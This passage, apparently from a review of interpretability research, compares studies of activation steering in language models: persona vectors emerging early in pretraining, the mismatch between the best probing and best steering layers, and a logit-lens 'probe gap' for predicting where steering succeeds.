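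Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* by scaling each push to the average length of the residual-stream vectors. They asked OLMo-3-7B to write as characters with opposite traits and took the difference between the average activations. The resulting directions could steer the model after 0.22% of its pretraining. The direction for "evil" reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, which in Pythia would be before step 6,000. The direction for humour had little effect even at the end of pretraining.

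Steering can therefore work very early in training, at least for broad traits that show up over many generated words. These directions came from text the model had written in character, and they were applied throughout its reply. Xun's came from a probe, and success meant changing the margin of a single answer. The delay in Pythia may be due more to that method and those tasks than to training in general.

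### Choosing a layer by what a probe can read

A direction that steers a model at one layer may fail at another. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the best layer for reading an emotion with the best layer for steering it, in three models that accept text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions at each layer. They then took a direction for an emotion, based on the difference between emotional and neutral examples, and added it to one layer at a time. They used a separate classifier to measure how much of the emotion appeared in the generated text.

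| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

Adding the direction for joy at layer 27, the last layer in Qwen (numbering starts at 0), raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.021, while a random direction raised it by 0.019. Adding the joy direction at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times as much as at layer 27. The paper emphasises a 26-fold advantage over layer 27, but that figure comes from steering four layers at once, which raised the probability by 0.549.

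The distances between layers also make the separation look sharper than it is. In Qwen, the probe had reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering peaked, so the best layer for steering was also a good one for reading. Wang and colleagues had specified two alternative tests of the separation in advance. All three models passed the distance test, but none passed the other, which required a correlation between probing and steering below 0.30. In MiniCPM, a separate test of steering at four layers found no clear effect, so its best steering layer is doubtful.

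Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to choose which layer to steer without testing every one. Billa uses the logit lens's accuracy, or how often its top token is the right answer, to measure how well the concept is aligned with the output. Billa then trains a small network to adjust the vector before the unembedding and measures the accuracy again. The adjusted accuracy minus the lens's accuracy, which Billa calls the probe gap, measures how much information is present but not yet aligned.

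For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," in Gemma-2-2B, the adjusted reading was right 91% of the time at layer 5, while the plain lens was never right before layer 18. Steering with a difference of averages worked only in the late layers. Across about two dozen concepts, each with two possible answers, the lens's best accuracy and the largest steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both measures are near zero. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but it stayed above 0.8 in the other three models.

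Linear probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing. So the information they read was linearly encoded, but not in a form the unembedding could use. Billa instead describes concepts with a large probe gap as nonlinearly encoded. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which layer to steer. For the sequences, steering at the layer chosen by probe accuracy raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer.

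In both studies, as in Pythia, a high probe score was a bad guide to where steering would work, but the two studies support different alternatives. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the emotion word typically entered the logit lens's top 50 only at layer 23, so Billa's rule would have excluded the earlier layers where steering was most effective. The difference probably comes from the output each study measured. Billa scored the next token, and a direction aligned with the unembedding can raise that score directly. Wang and colleagues scored up to 80 tokens of text, so later layers and positions could act on the added vector. Nadaf's function vectors, which worked at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the swaps that changed Claude's answers are further reasons not to treat a logit lens that shows nothing relevant as proof that steering will fail.

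Billa's rule fits the early Pythia checkpoints, where probes read the variable but the output hardly reflected it. It fits the final checkpoints less well. By step 143,000, the output of the 2.8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.968, so the variable must have been well aligned with the output by the last layer, but Xun's steering still had no detectable effect (z = −0.56). Xun steered at a single site in each case, which may have been too early in the network. Billa did move some concepts in finished Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters by using differences of averages and searching over layers. The target word's probability rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points on average, and choosing the best layer for each concept somewhat inflates even that gain.
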